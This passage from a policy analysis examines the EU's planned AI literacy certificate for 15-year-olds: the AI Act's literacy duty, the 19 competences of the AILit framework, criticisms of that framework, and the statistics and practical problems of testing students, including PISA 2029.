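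The record of Council recommendations is similar. In 2011, the Council recommended policies to reduce early school leaving, and the share of young people leaving school early fell from about 13% to about 9% by 2024. But the share had already been falling for a decade, so other causes clearly contributed. Basic skills got worse over the same period despite repeated EU attention.

In its June resolution, the Council of the EU summarised a Commission evaluation of the cooperation on education since 2021. The Commission found that this cooperation had inspired national reforms, but it also listed a "lack of systematic evidence" of national reforms that followed EU initiatives. Both can be true if the Commission found a few good examples and nobody kept a full record. Without systematic evidence, the Commission cannot say how often governments act on its recommendations, or how many of the reforms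 would have happened anyway.

Shared targets do not seem much stronger. The EU wants 80% of adults to have at least basic digital skills by 2030. Only 60% have them so far, below the 65.5% needed by 2025 to stay on course, and the Commission forecasts about 68.5% for 2030, according to EPR's *2026 State of the Digital Decade Report Shows Progress* (2026).

A recommendation probably has more effect when the EU follows it up with regular scrutiny or money. Every year, in the European Semester, the Commission reviews each country's economic and social policies and proposes recommendations for it. On 24 November 2026, the Commission proposed a Council of the European Union recommendation on workers' skills that pays particular attention to AI. It wrote that later country-specific recommendations may take up the issues the draft raises. The Commission based the draft on the treaty's employment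 chapter, which gives the EU another way to comment on the skills students leave school with, but still no power over what schools teach.

Between 2021 and 2026, the EU's pandemic recovery fund paid governments for completing reforms they had agreed with the Commission, many of them in response to such recommendations. The Commission has not tied any comparable payment to the certificate.

### The AI literacy duty in the AI Act

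One EU rule on AI literacy is binding, but it gives students no rights. Article 4 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, has applied since 2 February 2025. According to the European Commission, it requires organisations that provide or use AI systems to ensure sufficient AI literacy among their staff and others who deal with the systems on their behalf. National market surveillance authorities, which also check that products on sale are safe, enforce the rule.

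A school that uses AI software for marking is one of these organisations, so the duty covers the teachers who use it. It does not cover a student who asks a chatbot about homework, because the student is not acting on the school's behalf. Article 4 mainly treats students as people affected by AI, whom an organisation should consider when deciding what its staff need to know. For instance, a teacher who relies on marking software should understand that it may misjudge an unusual essay. A student cannot use Article 4 to demand lessons or a certificate.

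The EU could impose this duty because the AI Act rests largely on the EU's power to regulate the single market, where it may harmonise national laws. Article 165 prevents the EU from making AI lessons compulsory for students, because that would concern the content of teaching.

In November 2025, the Commission proposed to soften the duty in its Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments meant to simplify EU digital law. Organisations would no longer be directly obliged to ensure their staff's AI literacy. Instead, the Commission and member states would encourage them to do so. A head can check the latest consolidated text of Article 4 to see what the school must do for its teachers. The change would not affect students, because both the original article and the proposed replacement are about staff.

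## What would students be expected to know and do?

The AI Literacy Framework contains 19 competences, ranging from noticing that an app uses AI to improving an AI system for other people. Most concern judgement, and very few involve programming. The framework has no separate list for 15-year-olds, so the Commission still has to decide which of the 19 a student needs for the certificate, and at what level.

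### What the framework means by AI literacy

The European Commission published a definition of AI literacy in June as the "technical knowledge, durable skills, and future-ready attitudes" that people need to thrive in a world influenced by AI. Durable skills are those that will still be useful when today's chatbots are no longer in use. AI literacy enables students to engage with, create with, manage and shape AI while judging its benefits, risks and ethical implications.

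"Thrive" is vague, but the official German edition, *Lernende für das KI-Zeitalter befähigen* (OECD and European Union, 2026), states more clearly that using AI tools neither builds the competences nor depends on them. A teenager who talks to a chatbot every day may therefore be no more literate than one who never does. A certificate for spending a set number of hours with a chatbot would not fit this definition.

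### The 19 competences

The competences fall into four domains. Engage with AI is the foundation. Create with AI and Manage AI build on it side by side, and Shape AI comes last because it draws on the other three and may take extra time and support. The table paraphrases each competence and one classroom activity for it from the text published by the European Commission and the OECD.

| Competence | What the student can do | Example of an activity |
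|---|---|---|
| Engage 1 | Notice where AI is at work and how it influences people | Sort devices and apps into "AI" and "not AI" |
| Engage 2 | Explain how an AI system works without describing it as a person | Correct phrases such as "AI understands" |
| Engage 3 | Decide whether to accept, revise or reject what AI produces | Check a chatbot's restaurant tips for a tourist |
| Engage 4 | Explain how recommendations can inform or narrow a person's view | Compare a music app's suggestions with one's own favourites |
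| Engage 5 | Compare how AI systems use energy and natural resources | Compare training a large model with a household's energy use |
| Engage 6 | Explain how AI can amplify society's biases | Find out why facial recognition performs differently across groups |
| Engage 7 | Judge whether a use of AI fits ethical principles | Weigh personalised discounts against privacy |
| Create 1 | Use AI to develop one's own ideas | Brainstorm alone, then look at AI's suggestions |
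| Create 2 | Turn ideas into texts, images or prototypes with several tools | Design a concept for a new school club |
| Create 3 | Get useful feedback from AI and improve work with it | Mark which changes to an essay came from AI |
| Create 4 | Judge when AI respects or violates authorship | Discuss AI music that imitates a famous artist |
| Manage 1 | Decide whether a task calls for AI | Defend a choice between "AI only" and "human only" |
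| Manage 2 | Choose a suitable kind of AI system | Compare a thermostat's fixed rules with image recognition |
| Manage 3 | Break up a problem and give AI the right parts | Make the same product with and without AI |
| Manage 4 | Monitor AI's work and step in when necessary | Discuss when a person should override a self-driving car |
| Shape 1 | Find out what a system is for, whom it serves and where it fails | Read a developer's summary of a model's data, uses and limits |
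| Shape 2 | Test a system against clear criteria | Define what makes a music recommendation good |
| Shape 3 | Choose data with its effect on the results in mind | Compare surveys of a class, a year group and a school |
| Shape 4 | Improve a system so that it serves people better | Design health alerts for people with asthma |

Many of these activities need no AI tool, which helps schools that cannot or do not want to give students access to one. Shape AI aims to show students that people decide how AI systems behave. It is less technical than it sounds, and the authors state that they do not expect students to develop commercial products.

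### Knowledge, skills and attitudes

Each competence draws on three lists: 17 statements of knowledge, seven skills and six attitudes. For Engage 3, a student needs to know that AI can produce content without understanding its context, and that fluent text makes made-up claims hard to tell from facts. The student also needs the skill of critical thinking and the attitude of responsibility, so knowing that chatbots make mistakes is not enough if the student never checks their answers.

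In the AILit Framework document, Create 1 has exactly the same labels as Engage 7, and Create 4 has the same labels as Create 2, which looks like a copying error. The framework's interactive website links Create 4 to the statement that training data may include copyrighted work, which makes far more sense for a competence about authorship. Anyone writing the Commission's learning outcomes should start from the website.

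### What the framework expects at different ages

Each competence is described at a basic, intermediate and advanced level, but the levels are deliberately not tied to ages or school years. The stated reasons are that students come to school with very different experience of AI, and that teachers should start from what their own students can do.

Engage 3 shows how the levels work. At the basic level, students compare a chatbot's solution to a maths problem with the method their teacher taught. At the intermediate level, they check restaurant recommendations against other sources. At the advanced level, they test several AI-generated interpretations of a historical event against primary or secondary sources and defend the one they would put in a report.

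A 15-year-old could reasonably do all three, but the levels are not equally difficult across competences. The advanced activity for Shape 3 is a survey on which pet the class should get, with a bar chart of the results. Many ten-year-olds could do this. The advanced activity for Create 2 is a working light display with control code drafted by an AI assistant. If the Commission required the intermediate level for every competence, some parts of the certificate would be much harder than others.

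### One history essay, four domains

Suppose Lena, a 15-year-old student, has to write an essay on why the Berlin Wall fell on 9 November 1989. Her school allows chatbots for research and feedback but not for writing the text. Most of what she does in this example follows activities in the framework.

She first decides what to delegate, which is part of Manage AI. She splits the work into finding evidence, building an argument, drafting, revising and proofreading. The chatbot can suggest historians to read, summarise a long article and catch spelling mistakes. She builds the argument and writes the draft herself, because the essay is meant to teach her to do both. She gets the transcript of a press conference from an archive's website, since she needs the exact words and a chatbot may paraphrase them.

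Her work with the chatbot falls under Create with AI. Before asking it about causes, she writes down her own: the failing economy, the mass protests and Mikhail Gorbachev's refusal to send in Soviet troops. Then she asks what a historian who disagreed with her would add. The chatbot mentions that Hungary had opened its border with Austria that summer, which she had missed. Later she asks it to identify the weakest step in her draft, and she notes which suggestions she used so that she can acknowledge them.

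Lena also reads in the chatbot's answer that the East German government decided to open the Wall that evening. The date is right, but the claim is misleading, though plausible. The government had approved new travel rules that were due to start the next day. Its spokesman at the press conference, Günter Schabowski, mistakenly told reporters that the rules applied immediately, and crowds gathered at the crossings until the guards opened them. Lena finds this out by comparing the answer with her textbook and the transcript. In the terms of Engage 3, she revises the answer, and she now has to explain both the new travel rules and Schabowski's mistake in her essay.

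When the chatbot offers to write her conclusion, the student declines, because the school's rules forbid it and the conclusion is where she has to weigh the causes. She also doesn't upload the letters her grandmother wrote from Leipzig in 1989, because they contain other people's private affairs.

Finally, under Shape AI, she tests the tool by asking why Gorbachev brought down the Wall and then, in a new chat, why the protesters did. If it answers both without questioning the premises, she has learned that it tends to agree with whoever is asking. She might also ask whether it was trained more on Western accounts of 1989 than on East German ones. To improve it, she proposes that it point out when a question assumes a disputed cause.

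A good history teacher already teaches much of this as source criticism, so the framework adds less to a history lesson than its 19 competences might suggest. The newer parts are dividing the work and testing the tool. Lena also needs skills unrelated to AI, because she couldn't have caught the error about the Wall without reading a transcript closely.

### Who wrote it

The Commission and the OECD own the framework jointly, and the Commission paid part of the cost. CodeAI, the non-profit formerly called Code.org, managed the project, did research, drafted the text and processed the feedback. The document names seven CodeAI staff. The OECD's PISA Governing Board, which represents the governments that take part in PISA, approved the text on 8 April 2026.

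The brothers Hadi and Ali Partovi founded Code.org in 2013. It became known for the Hour of Code, an introduction to programming that millions of students have taken. Its donors have included Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Facebook. It also helped start TeachAI, an alliance of education groups and companies that advised on the framework.

The document names 12 outside experts, two of whom took part only some of the time. They come from universities, public bodies and education organisations in Europe, North America and Uruguay. One is Romina Cachia of the Commission's Joint Research Centre, who co-wrote the latest version of DigComp. Another, Florian Rampelt, works for the Stifterverband, a German association supported by companies and foundations. The Stifterverband coordinated German feedback on the draft and was responsible for the German translation, according to AI Campus' *AI Literacy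 Framework published by OECD and the European Commission* (2026). AI Campus, a learning platform connected with the Stifterverband, is now developing courses based on the framework.

### What changed after the draft

The consultation on the draft ran from May to October 2025 and drew comments from more than 2,000 people in over 100 countries. Teachers gave 41% of the survey responses, young people 3%, unions and professional associations 2%, and parents 1%. Education ministries from 11 EU countries also took part, including those of France, Poland and Spain.

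Respondents liked the content overall but had five main requests, which the OECD and European Union report in an appendix. They wanted more on how students reflect on their own thinking, more room for students to make decisions about AI, more scepticism, more on environmental harm, and levels that teachers could use for planning.

The three levels were the most useful change. The draft had given one primary and one secondary example for each competence, according to *An AI Literacy Framework*, a guide for American teachers from AVID Open Access. The new levels show progress in more detail, but the final text is less specific about age than the draft because it drops the primary and secondary labels.

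The revised version has 19 competences, down from 22 in the draft by the European Commission and the OECD. The fourth domain, called "Designing AI" in the draft, now uses the word "Shape", which suits the activities better because students mostly examine systems and suggest changes to them.

The final text says more about well-being than the earlier version. It cites a survey in which 72% of American teenagers said they had used AI companions, chatbots designed for personal conversation. The first statement of knowledge is now that AI is not human, and one activity has students look for features that keep people talking, such as daily streaks or answers that agree too readily. The European Commission's project team adds, in its account of the revision, that choosing not to use AI can be a responsible decision. The final text gives more support to Mînzatu's phrase "know when to switch off"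 than the earlier version did.

According to slides by Kivinen (2025), a member of the expert group, the draft had five areas of knowledge, including "AI Reshapes Work and Human Roles". The final version has four and omits that one. The subject may have seemed too uncertain to teach as knowledge. Dropping it is still odd, given how often politicians cite jobs as a reason for AI literacy.

### Criticisms of the content

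The most obvious worry is industry influence. An organisation whose donors include technology companies drafted much of the framework. Its short definitions of generative and predictive AI come from Microsoft, part of its definition of an AI agent comes from IBM, and figures on teenagers' AI use come from a survey for Google. Companies also benefit from the framework. For example, Microsoft's *Use the AI Literacy Framework to clarify decisions* is a training module for schools built around it.

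The framework discloses the organisations involved and describes the consultation in detail, but it does not answer this objection directly. It also teaches students that companies may train AI on data they obtained without consent and that chatbots may be built to persuade, so it is not an advertisement. If the donors had any influence, it is more likely to show in what the framework assumes. The competences in Create with AI, a fifth of the total, all assume that students will use AI for creative work or at least study what it produces. A more sceptical group might have started by asking whether they should.

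Some respondents similarly called the draft too positive about AI in students' lives. In response, the revised version includes more on manipulation, overreliance and the option of refusing to use AI. That answers the criticism reasonably well, although a teacher with little time could still pick the enjoyable activities and skip the critical ones.

The framework addresses power and labour to some extent, so the criticism that it neglects them is only partly fair. Students at the advanced level of Engage 6 analyse how companies and institutions use AI to serve their own interests. A knowledge statement also mentions the people who label data and moderate harmful content, often under unequal conditions. But none of the 57 classroom activities covers those workers or why a few companies own most of the leading models. Teachers are encouraged to adapt the activities, so a social studies teacher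 could add these topics.

Environmental impact gets more attention. It has its own competence, Engage 5, and the framework suggests that users ask whether a less resource-intensive tool would do. The framework presents this as a response to the consultation. Judging the scale of the impact is harder. Students who compare the electricity used to train a large model with one household's use will see a huge number, but the model may serve millions of people. To decide whether Lena's use of a chatbot matters, they also need to know how much energy a single question uses.

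Computer science teachers may find too little on how models work. A student can satisfy most of the framework by knowing that AI finds patterns in data and produces probable outputs, without learning how a language model builds a sentence one piece at a time. The framework's stated reasons are that its concepts were chosen to outlast particular tools and that students do not have to become engineers. That is sensible for a certificate meant for everyone, but explaining how a model builds a sentence would help students understand why a chatbot can give two different answers to the same question, which the framework expects them to know.

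Some of what students would learn is also presented as more certain than the research supports. They would be taught that AI only simulates understanding, critical thinking and originality. Researchers disagree about whether large models understand anything, partly because they disagree about what understanding is. It is wise to discourage 15-year-olds from treating a chatbot as a friend, but an examiner should not mark a student down for saying that it is an open question whether AI understands.

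*Why I applaud AILit, and why I’m asking for more*, a blog post by CAQA Resources, an Australian supplier of training materials, criticised the draft for having few experts from Africa, South-East Asia or the Middle East and for fitting vocational training poorly. The consultation reached people on every continent, but the final list of experts still includes nobody based in Africa or Asia. The final version lists vocational teachers among those who should teach AI literacy, but most activities still take place in a general classroom. An apprentice electrician would learn more from checking an AI-generated wiring plan than from planning a tourist's day out.

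Singh (2026), in *We finally have a definition*, praised the structure but objected that it came with no credential and no money for training teachers. The Commission has since announced a credential.

### How it compares with UNESCO's framework and DigComp

UNESCO, the UN agency for education and culture, published its *AI competency framework for students* in 2024. It has 12 competences in four areas: a human-centred mindset, ethics, AI techniques and applications, and the design of AI systems. The three levels are "understand", "apply" and "create". UNESCO's framework goes further into building AI than the Commission and OECD's, and students at the highest level are supposed to create their own tools. It also treats ethics as a separate area, while the Commission and the OECD spread it across all four domains. Their version is easier to use in a history or language lesson, but ethics can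 go untaught when no subject has the main responsibility for it.

DigComp 3.0, published in 2025, is for citizens of all ages and covers everything from online safety to solving technical problems. It has 21 competences, and a policy brief from the think tank interface notes that AI appears across its areas. DigComp contains hundreds of learning outcomes, sorted by level, which the Commission could adapt for the certificate. It would be too broad as the only basis, since a student might do well on passwords and spreadsheets but know little about AI. The AI Literacy Framework is the better starting point for deciding what the certificate should cover, and DigComp is a useful model for stating those requirements precisely.

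### Does it fit AI as it is in late 2026?

The framework mainly covers AI systems that answer questions or make recommendations. As of late 2026, AI agents can also log in to a person's email, calendar or shopping account and act there. The German edition defines agents in its glossary, but none of the 19 competences or their activities mentions them.

Manage AI still covers much of what students need. Under Manage 4, they set checkpoints, compare progress with a goal and step in when the system goes wrong. For example, Lena could let an agent search her library account for books but require it to ask before it reserves one or sends a message. However, the framework doesn't cover permissions, which actions can be undone, or the risk that an agent will follow instructions that may be hidden in a web page. As a result, a student who checks every sentence in an essay might still give an agent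 full access to her email.

Several activities depend on students finding mistakes made by AI, but these mistakes are becoming rarer in ordinary schoolwork as models improve. If, for illustration, a chatbot gets one fact in 50 wrong, a student who checks ten facts has about an 82% chance of finding no error. After a few such exercises, she may reasonably conclude that checking is a waste of time.

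Teachers can respond by planting errors, or by teaching students to check the claims on which their argument depends. The advanced history activity in Engage 3 has aged better than the maths one because it asks students to compare interpretations, and an account can be misleading even when every date in it is right. The competences fit late 2026 fairly well, but many of the activities do not. The Commission can replace an activity much more easily than it can renegotiate a competence with the OECD.

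### From framework to syllabus

The framework has 57 learner expectations, three for each competence. If a class spent one lesson on each, at one lesson a week, it would need about a year and a half. The authors accept that teachers can't cover everything in equal depth and leave the selection to them. A certificate that is supposed to mean the same thing in several countries needs a common selection, and a school then needs several other decisions:

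- which expectations students should meet by the age of 15, and which they should have met in primary school;
- which subjects will cover them, in how many lessons and in what order;
- which facts and terms students must know, since "understand that biases can exist" can take five minutes or a month;
- which tools students may use, at what age and with what protection for their data;
- what counts as good enough, which the planned assessment guidance will have to settle.

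Translation also needs attention, because a student in Vienna could face a harder question than one in Dublin even before anyone sets a pass mark. Under Engage 6, the English edition has students explain how AI could be used to amplify "societal biases". The German edition has them also explain how it can increase social inequality, which is a broader subject.

The final outcomes will have to be much more specific than the framework. For Engage 3, one might read: "Given a one-page chatbot answer on a topic they have studied and two reliable sources, students find the claims the sources contradict, correct them and explain how each correction affects the conclusion." A teacher could plan two or three lessons from that sentence, and a student would know what to practise.

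## How can a 15-year-old's AI literacy be tested?

The most informative way to test AI literacy is to set students a realistic task, such as checking a chatbot's answer against other sources, and score what they do. Such tests are slow and expensive. A short multiple-choice test costs much less, but it mostly measures knowledge, and whether a student near the pass mark passes depends heavily on luck. The Commission has not yet said which kind of test it prefers.

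### From competence to pass mark

Engage 3 in the AI Literacy Framework is the competence of deciding whether to accept, revise or reject what AI produces. Nobody can test that directly, because AI can produce anything from a song to a medical diagnosis. A test writer has to narrow it down in four steps:

1. **Learning outcome.** Students use two reliable sources to correct a one-page chatbot answer, and they explain how each correction affects the conclusion.
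2. **Task.** The page is about the fall of the Berlin Wall, and the sources are a textbook extract and the transcript of Schabowski's press conference. The test writer has planted three errors in the page.
3. **Score.** Students earn one point for finding each error, one for correcting it and one for explaining why it matters. A tenth point goes to those who leave the true claims alone, since a student who marked every sentence as wrong would also find all three errors.
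4. **Pass mark.** Four tasks like this make a 40-point test, and someone has to decide how many points are enough.

The Angoff method is a common way to set the pass mark. A panel of teachers imagines a student who only just deserves the certificate and estimates how many points that student would get on each task. If the panel's average estimates for four tasks are 7, 6, 6 and 5, the pass mark is their sum, 24. Another panel might arrive at 22 or 27, so the pass mark is a judgement, but one that the panel can explain.

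A written description of what a passing student can do also helps. The OECD has drafted such descriptions for its PISA 2029 test of media and AI literacy. *Navigating an Evolving Digital World* (Vargas-Madriz, Piacentini and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of a competence close to Engage 3. At the low level, students look at who wrote something and whether the source is credible. At the intermediate level, they also read laterally, leaving a page to see what other sources report, and notice when someone presents accurate information in a misleading way. At the high level, they seek out different perspectives and allow for their own tendency to believe what suits them. The Commission could aim for the intermediate level, but a panel would still have to translate that description into points.

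A student who knows a lot about 1989 will find errors in a chatbot's answer about 1989 more easily than one who doesn't, even if both are equally careful with chatbots. Using four different topics reduces this advantage. But four tasks for each of the framework's 19 competences would make 76 tasks, which would take almost 13 hours at ten minutes each, so any practical test has to leave out most of the framework.

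### Four kinds of test

| Type | What it measures | What it costs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rating questionnaire | How competent students think they are | A few minutes and no marking | Whether they are right |
| Multiple-choice test | Knowledge and judgement of short cases | A lot to write well, almost nothing to mark | Noticing a problem without a hint |
| Performance test in a simulated environment | What students do with sources and tools | Software, trials and often human markers | Long projects, and habits outside the test |
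| Portfolio judged by a teacher | Longer work and how it developed | Many hours of teachers' time | Who did the work, and whether another teacher would agree |

For Engage 3, a questionnaire might have students rate the statement "I check important claims made by a chatbot" from 1 to 5. A careful student who knows how much she misses may give herself a lower rating than a less careful student who has never noticed a chatbot's mistake.

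A multiple-choice question could quote one sentence from a chatbot and offer four sources for checking it. This would test whether students can recognise a good source, but not whether they can work out which sentence to doubt, which is often the hardest part. Students who guess would also be right a quarter of the time. The Berlin Wall task avoids both problems, but someone has to read the students' explanations.

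Lena, the student writing about the Berlin Wall, could submit a portfolio containing her essay and notes on which of the chatbot's claims she checked and what she changed. Her teacher would see three weeks of decisions that no one-hour test can capture. If each portfolio takes 15 minutes to read, a class of 25 takes more than six hours. A second marker helps because teachers differ in how strict they are, but doubles the marking time. The rate at which two markers agree can also be misleading, because two teachers who each pass 80% of students at random will agree on about 68% of them.

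A sensible certificate would probably combine multiple-choice questions for knowledge with a few performance tasks for skills. Portfolios suit teaching better than certification, unless schools have the resources to check them. Self-ratings can help students reflect but should not count towards the result.

### What validation studies have found

In *How to Assess AI Literacy*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) compared 288 practising and trainee teachers' ratings of their own AI literacy with their test scores. The teachers, all in Taiwan, rated themselves on 15 statements and answered 25 multiple-choice questions covering the same four areas: understanding AI, using it, evaluating it and ethics. The ratings correlated weakly with the scores, and some teachers overestimated their literacy while others underestimated it.

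The participants were adults, so the result may not apply exactly to 15-year-olds. But there is little reason to expect teenagers to judge themselves better than their teachers do, and a certificate based on self-ratings would reward confidence.

Fewer studies have thoroughly evaluated tests for school students. Zhang and colleagues cite one exception, a test of AI concepts that researchers validated with 981 middle school students and then used before and after a course. That sample is respectable for a concept test, but knowing the concepts is only part of Engage 3.

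The sample in *From School AI Readiness to Student AI Literacy* (2026) is far larger, at more than 1.8 million vocational students. They took an adapted version of GLAT, a test of generative AI literacy that Jin, Martinez-Maldonado, Gašević and Yan published in 2025. Its reliability was 0.63, meaning that 63% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between students and the rest was due to chance. The original GLAT reached 0.80 with 355 university students, so a test that works well for one group can be much less reliable when adapted for another.

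The researchers considered 0.63 modest but acceptable for a short test of a large population. That is reasonable for comparing groups. A sample of 1.8 million makes the average very precise, but it doesn't make any one student's score more precise.

Only 8% of students correctly answered the researchers' hardest question, and it barely separated strong students from weak ones. If it had four options, blind guessing would have produced about 25% correct answers, so most students must have found a wrong answer more attractive. They may have shared a misconception, or the question may have been unclear. The researchers kept it because its content mattered and the sample was so large. An exam board should be stricter about keeping such a question in a certificate test, because a single point could decide whether a student passes.

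### How often the wrong students pass

The following numbers are invented. Suppose scores on the 40-point test have a standard deviation (SD) of 6 points, and the test's reliability is 0.80. The standard error of measurement is the typical distance between the score a student gets on the day and the student's true score, meaning the average over many equivalent tests:

SD × √(1 − reliability) = 6 × √0.20 ≈ 2.7 points

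Jonas has a true score of 22, and the pass mark is 24. He should fail, but he will pass if measurement error adds at least 2 points, which is about 0.75 standard errors. If the errors are normally distributed, this happens about 23% of the time. A student with a true score of 26 has the same chance of failing.

The table shows what changes with reliability. The fourth column assumes that the average student is exactly at the pass mark, where mistakes are most common. The last column assumes that the test with a reliability of 0.80 takes 40 minutes and that its writers change its length by adding or removing questions of the same quality.

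| Reliability | Standard error | Chance that Jonas passes | Students who get the wrong result | Length of test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.63 | 3.6 points | 29% | 21% | 17 minutes |
| 0.80 | 2.7 points | 23% | 15% | 40 minutes |
| 0.90 | 1.9 points | 15% | 10% | 90 minutes |

Raising the reliability to 0.90 would be a clear improvement, but the test would take more than twice as long, and one student in ten would still get the wrong result. It would take less testing time to give extra tasks only to students who score close to the pass mark, because they are much more likely than the others to get the wrong result.

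Resits produce more undeserved passes and fewer undeserved failures. If Jonas may try twice, his chance of passing at least once rises to about 40% at a reliability of 0.80, even if he learns nothing in between. The student with a true score of 26 has only about a 5% chance of failing both times. This is a good trade-off for a voluntary certificate meant to encourage students, but a worse one if schools or employers start using it to select people.

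### The PISA 2029 test

The most ambitious performance test under development is PISA's Media and AI Literacy assessment. It covers five competences: using digital tools, analysing and evaluating content, taking part in online discussions and joint work, creating content, and acting ethically. The expert group recommends spending a quarter of the testing time on analysing and evaluating content and another quarter on creating it. Vargas-Madriz and Piacentini's draft draws on the AI Literacy Framework but covers media more broadly, so a student could do well on parts of the test that have little to do with AI.

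Students will do short and long tasks. In one short example, they decide when they would use a chatbot. In another, they judge whether an image is an advertisement, or whether AI made it, and explain their answer.

The long tasks take place on a simulated computer. In the worked example from Vargas-Madriz and colleagues, the student plays a journalist whose manager sends a trending news story through a chat tool:

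1. The student opens the story in a simulated browser.
2. The student types search terms, gets a list of results and opens some of them in new tabs. The pages differ in quality and in how much they reveal about their authors.
3. The student reports back that the story is accurate, partly accurate or inaccurate, and adds links and evidence.
4. The student may then write a social media post with help from a simulated AI system.

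This comes much closer to Engage 3 than a multiple-choice question does. The computer can also record what students do as they work, so markers could distinguish a student who opened three sources from one who guessed. They would have to interpret these records carefully, because a student who already knows the subject may need only one source.

The OECD slides *PISA 2029 Media and AI Literacy Assessment* give the assessment's length as one hour, plus six minutes of questions about attitudes and habits. The hour is part of a two-hour PISA test that also covers reading, mathematics and science, according to the OECD's *First Draft PISA 2029 Technical Standards* (2026).

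The OECD had released the draft framework by early February 2026, when Media & Learning's *OECD releases first draft of the PISA 2029 MAIL Assessment Framework* reported it. The experts responsible for the questionnaires first met in Brussels in May, according to the University of Melbourne's *Professor Therese N. Hopfenbeck appointed Chair*. The final draft of the technical standards was due to go to PISA's Governing Board in October. A field trial will follow in 2028 and the main survey in 2029, according to The Educator's *World’s biggest education test to assess students on AI literacy*. The OECD plans to revise the levels after a pilot study and the field trial.

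The Commission's pilot should already be under way when the OECD tries out its PISA tasks, and the OECD keeps those tasks secret so that it can use them in the main survey. So the Commission can copy the format, but it will have to write its own tasks.

### Why PISA cannot certify a student

PISA measures countries by testing a sample of their students. According to ACER, the Australian research council that runs PISA for the OECD, 760,000 students represented about 33 million in 2025, which is about one in 43. The draft standards for 2029 require at least 6,300 students from 170 schools in most countries, so very few 15-year-olds will take the test.

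PISA also gives different students different questions, so testing everyone would not solve the problem. This lets it cover far more material than one person could get through in two hours, and it works for averages because individual errors largely cancel out. With the invented standard error of 2.7 points, the measurement error in the average of 6,300 students would be about 0.03 points, but Jonas's own score would be as uncertain as before.

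PISA's statisticians also use information from the student questionnaire, including family background, to estimate the distribution of scores in a country. This improves the estimates for groups but would be unfair in a certificate, because two students with identical test answers could get different estimates if one had richer parents.

The OECD tells countries taking part in the test not to coach students for it or offer rewards linked to their results. A certificate is such a reward, and schools are expected to prepare students for it.

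### When students use AI in the test

A current chatbot can do the Berlin Wall task in seconds if a student pastes in the page and both sources. Schools can prevent this reasonably well in an hour-long classroom test by supervising students, collecting their phones and using school computers that block other programs. These measures don't work for a portfolio that students put together at home. Software for detecting AI-written text doesn't solve the problem either, because it wrongly flags some honest students' work and misses AI-written text that other students have edited.

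A short conversation is more useful. A teacher can pick two claims from Lena's notes and ask why she rejected one and kept the other. At five minutes per student, this takes about two hours for a class of 25. A student could still memorise an explanation, but preparing for unpredictable questions about their essay involves learning much of what it was meant to teach.

PISA supervises its tests more strictly than most schools could. The OECD bars the students' relatives and their own reading, mathematics and science teachers from running a session, and prefers people from outside the school. If thousands of schools offer the certificate, their own teachers will probably supervise the test. Schools will also hold it on different days, so students who take it early can tell others the questions unless there are several versions of equal difficulty.

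Blocking all AI is also a problem because much of the framework is about working with it. Test writers can include a simulated chatbot with prepared replies, which gives every student the same errors to find, but it can only handle questions its designers expected. A real chatbot can respond to unexpected questions, but it may give one student a false answer and another a correct one, so they no longer take the same test. Prepared replies are fairer for testing how students check an answer, while a real chatbot is better for testing how they divide up a problem or improve a request.

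### Questions that age

Some questions about AI go out of date within a year or two. Zhang and colleagues included a question about "temperature", a setting that makes a chatbot's output more or less varied. Most students never see this setting in the apps they use. Spotting AI-generated images is an even clearer example, because looking for hands with six fingers no longer works on most new images. By 2029, a task based on the image alone may measure luck more than skill. The task could still measure skill if it let students find out where the image came from.

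The IEA (2025), which runs the ICILS test of digital skills, also says that progress is hard to measure in a field that keeps changing. It plans to add a focus on AI to the test in 2028.

The best remedy is to test judgement that will outlast particular tools. Lisa Rodgers, ACER's chief executive, told The Educator that good assessment of AI literacy measures whether students engage critically and responsibly, rather than whether they can use a specific tool. The Berlin Wall task should therefore last fairly well, but its planted errors have to resemble mistakes that chatbots still make, or students will be practising how to spot errors they no longer meet.

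Test writers can also replace old questions regularly, but they need to keep some the same from year to year to tell whether students improved or the test became easier. Those shared questions have to stay secret, and they also become outdated.

### Attitudes that students can fake

The framework includes attitudes such as responsibility, but a certificate is a poor way to measure them because students who want to pass will say they check what a chatbot tells them, even if they don't. PISA puts most of its questions about attitudes in a separate questionnaire. Its students gain nothing from a good result, so they have less reason to pretend, though some may still give the answer that sounds best.

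A better approach is to watch what students do. In a simulated browser, a test can record whether someone opens a second source without being told to. Vargas-Madriz and colleagues give a similar reason for the long tasks: students' answers to abstract questions may not match what they would do in the situation. In their own example, however, the manager's message tells students to verify the story and may come with a list of steps, so the task only measures whether they can check a claim when told to. Removing the instructions would reveal more about students' habits, but some would then fail because they did not understand the assignment.

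Students know they are taking a test even without instructions, so the certificate can show that a student is able to check an answer, but not whether they do so at home. Leaving attitudes out of the pass mark and discussing them in class would be more honest.

### Twenty-four languages

The EU has 24 official languages, and small differences in wording can make a task harder in some of them. A German student would read Schabowski's words in the original, while a Finnish student would read a translation that might remove the hesitation that made the press conference confusing.

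PISA usually has two translators work separately and someone else combine their versions. In the draft standards, the OECD forbids national teams to use machine translation or generative AI for this, although its contractors may use such tools under supervision for the second version. The simulated websites and apps in the new test are exempt from double translation. That saves money, but an awkward phrase in a browser menu could slow students down in just one country.

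Field trials can find some of the remaining translation problems. Researchers compare students who took the test in different languages but got the same total score. If the Finnish students do much worse on one task, its translation may be at fault. The comparison can't show that the whole Finnish test is too hard, because that would also lower the total scores used to match students.

Translating and trialling the test in every official EU language would be expensive. If the Commission wrote 30 tasks in English, two independent translations of each into the other 23 languages would make 1,380 translations. PISA's field trial requires at least 200 responses per question in each country's largest language. The same minimum in all 24 languages would require 144,000 responses, or 36,000 students doing four tasks each. The Commission would have to repeat part of this work whenever it replaced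 an outdated task. It would be wiser to pilot the test in a few languages and not claim that results are comparable across the EU.

### Reading ability counted as AI literacy

In PISA 2025, 31.3% of 15-year-olds in the EU scored below the minimum level in reading. Many of them would fail the Berlin Wall task, however much they know about chatbots, because they could not read three texts in ten minutes. The PISA expert group accepts that students need to read fluently before anyone can expect them to think critically about media and AI.

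Test writers can shorten texts, allow more time, or use audio or video. These changes help most when testing whether students understand how AI works. They are less suitable for Engage 3, because checking a written answer against written sources is partly a reading skill. A student who can do this only when someone reads everything aloud will have trouble doing it alone.

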